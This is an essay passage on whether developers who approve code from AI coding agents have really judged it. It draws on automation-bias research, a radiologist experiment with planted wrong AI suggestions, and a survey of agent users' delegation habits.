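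*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such agents, describes Bainbridge's evidence as industrial and pre-AI, and calls its application to code review an analogy. The analogy is imperfect because an industrial operator may have seconds to respond, while a reviewer can spend an afternoon on a diff. It fits better when a developer watches an agent and intervenes if something looks wrong. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. One of Bainbridge's remedies is to make the computer work by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient. For coding agents, this would mean making smaller changes at a slower pace.

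Researchers have since studied automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with less checking than it needs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a developer accepts the unsafe database query. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem the system did not flag, as when she overlooks the missing time limit because the AI reviewer left no comment about it.

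An experiment with radiologists comes close to testing whether real people's approvals are informative. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

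| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggestion was right, the inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the images correctly, and so agreed with the suggestion. When it was wrong, they gave wrong ratings for 80.2 per cent of the images. If all those errors came from following the suggestion, they accepted right and wrong suggestions about equally often, and their agreement was no evidence that a suggestion was right. This is the worst case, because some of them probably chose a different wrong rating. The very experienced radiologists accepted at most 54.5 per cent of the wrong suggestions, so their agreement was some evidence, but even they were far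 less accurate than usual. These figures do not show how often radiologists err with real systems, because the researchers chose how many suggestions would be wrong and the AI product did not exist.

Effort also seems to matter. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work. Wu and colleagues' respondents likewise cited the time rewriting would take. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, people also defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to check independently. If the same is true of programmers, they will defer most on large changes and unfamiliar subjects, where they are also least likely to catch a flaw.

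There is less evidence on code itself. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. They found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments drew their attention to the issues it raised.

Some remedies have worked in other fields. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice from an AI when they have to decide for themselves before seeing it. Explanations help when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. Otherwise, they can make people trust the answer more. The shop's developer could use the first remedy by listing, before she opens the diff, what a safe password reset must do. She could then check the code against that list, and would be less likely to judge it by how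 reasonable it looks.

### Has judgment moved to an earlier stage?

Even if Naur and Bainbridge are right, an optimist can argue that developers now exercise their judgment when they decide what to build, which tasks to give an agent, what it may do alone and which tests its work must pass. A good manager makes similar decisions without inspecting every piece of work. A developer who specifies that reset links must expire after an hour, and has a test for it, has judged something important even if she never reads the function.

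Wu and colleagues' survey gives this view some support. Seventy-three per cent of the agent users chose AI models according to the task's difficulty. About half did the work themselves when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and 65 per cent wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical or security-sensitive code. Users also gave agents somewhat less freedom in security work than in testing.

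Other results from the same survey fit less well with careful delegation. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to documentation. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation in autonomy, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1 per cent. If developers agreed on which work was safe to delegate, the kind of work should matter more. However, most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may come from developers matching autonomy to the task in different ways.

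Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not add safeguards to compensate, and they tended to approve agents' actions without close review more often. The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also tended to approve actions this way more often. The survey did not measure the outcomes of this work, so it cannot show whether their trust was misplaced.

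The test for whether an approval is informative also applies to delegation. Delegating shows judgment if the tasks a developer hands over are less likely to come back with serious flaws than the tasks she keeps. Someone who lets an agent write internal test data but reads every line of the login code may exercise more judgment than someone who skims both. Someone who delegates everything has not distinguished between tasks in this way.

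Specifying work in advance also takes knowledge. A developer cannot ask for a safeguard she has never heard of, though a checklist such as OWASP's can help. Developers who already know what the code must do can therefore move their judgment to this earlier stage. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), the plan for a study of how professionals decide whether to rely on such code, warns that pressure to preserve productivity gains may lead them to evaluate it less attentively. The same pressure could make them write shorter specifications.

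### Being responsible for code and having judged it

A person can be responsible for code without having judged it. People often settle the matter with the rule that whoever approves code is responsible for it, which may be a good rule but doesn't show that the approver judged the code. The person responsible for a change has to answer for it, repair it or pay for the damage. A person has judged the change if its quality influenced her decision. The owner of a small shop is responsible to her customers for a website whose code she cannot read. A colleague who reads the diff and spots an unsafe query has judged the code, although nobody would hold him responsible for it.

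A developer who approves code becomes responsible for it, whatever her reason for approving it and even if she does not understand it. Many of Wu and colleagues' respondents worried about this. Bainbridge saw a similar problem among the operators of automated plants, whose work was "very boring but very responsible" and gave them no chance to acquire the skills that the responsibility required. Naur also wanted programmers to have the status of responsible professionals, like engineers and lawyers, but he based their claim to it on their understanding of the program, which he called a theory.

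Responsibility can still improve judgment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias appears to vary with how accountable people are. A developer who expects to be called at night if the reset function fails has a reason to read it more carefully. But being accountable won't help her notice a danger she doesn't know about, or give her time to understand 20 changes she has to approve by the end of the day.

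Teams that accept unread code could record what each approval was based on, along with the approver's name. A developer who wrote "tests passed, nobody read the code" would still be just as responsible for it. But the next maintainer would know that there may be no one who can explain the function, and a colleague with spare time would know which code to read first.
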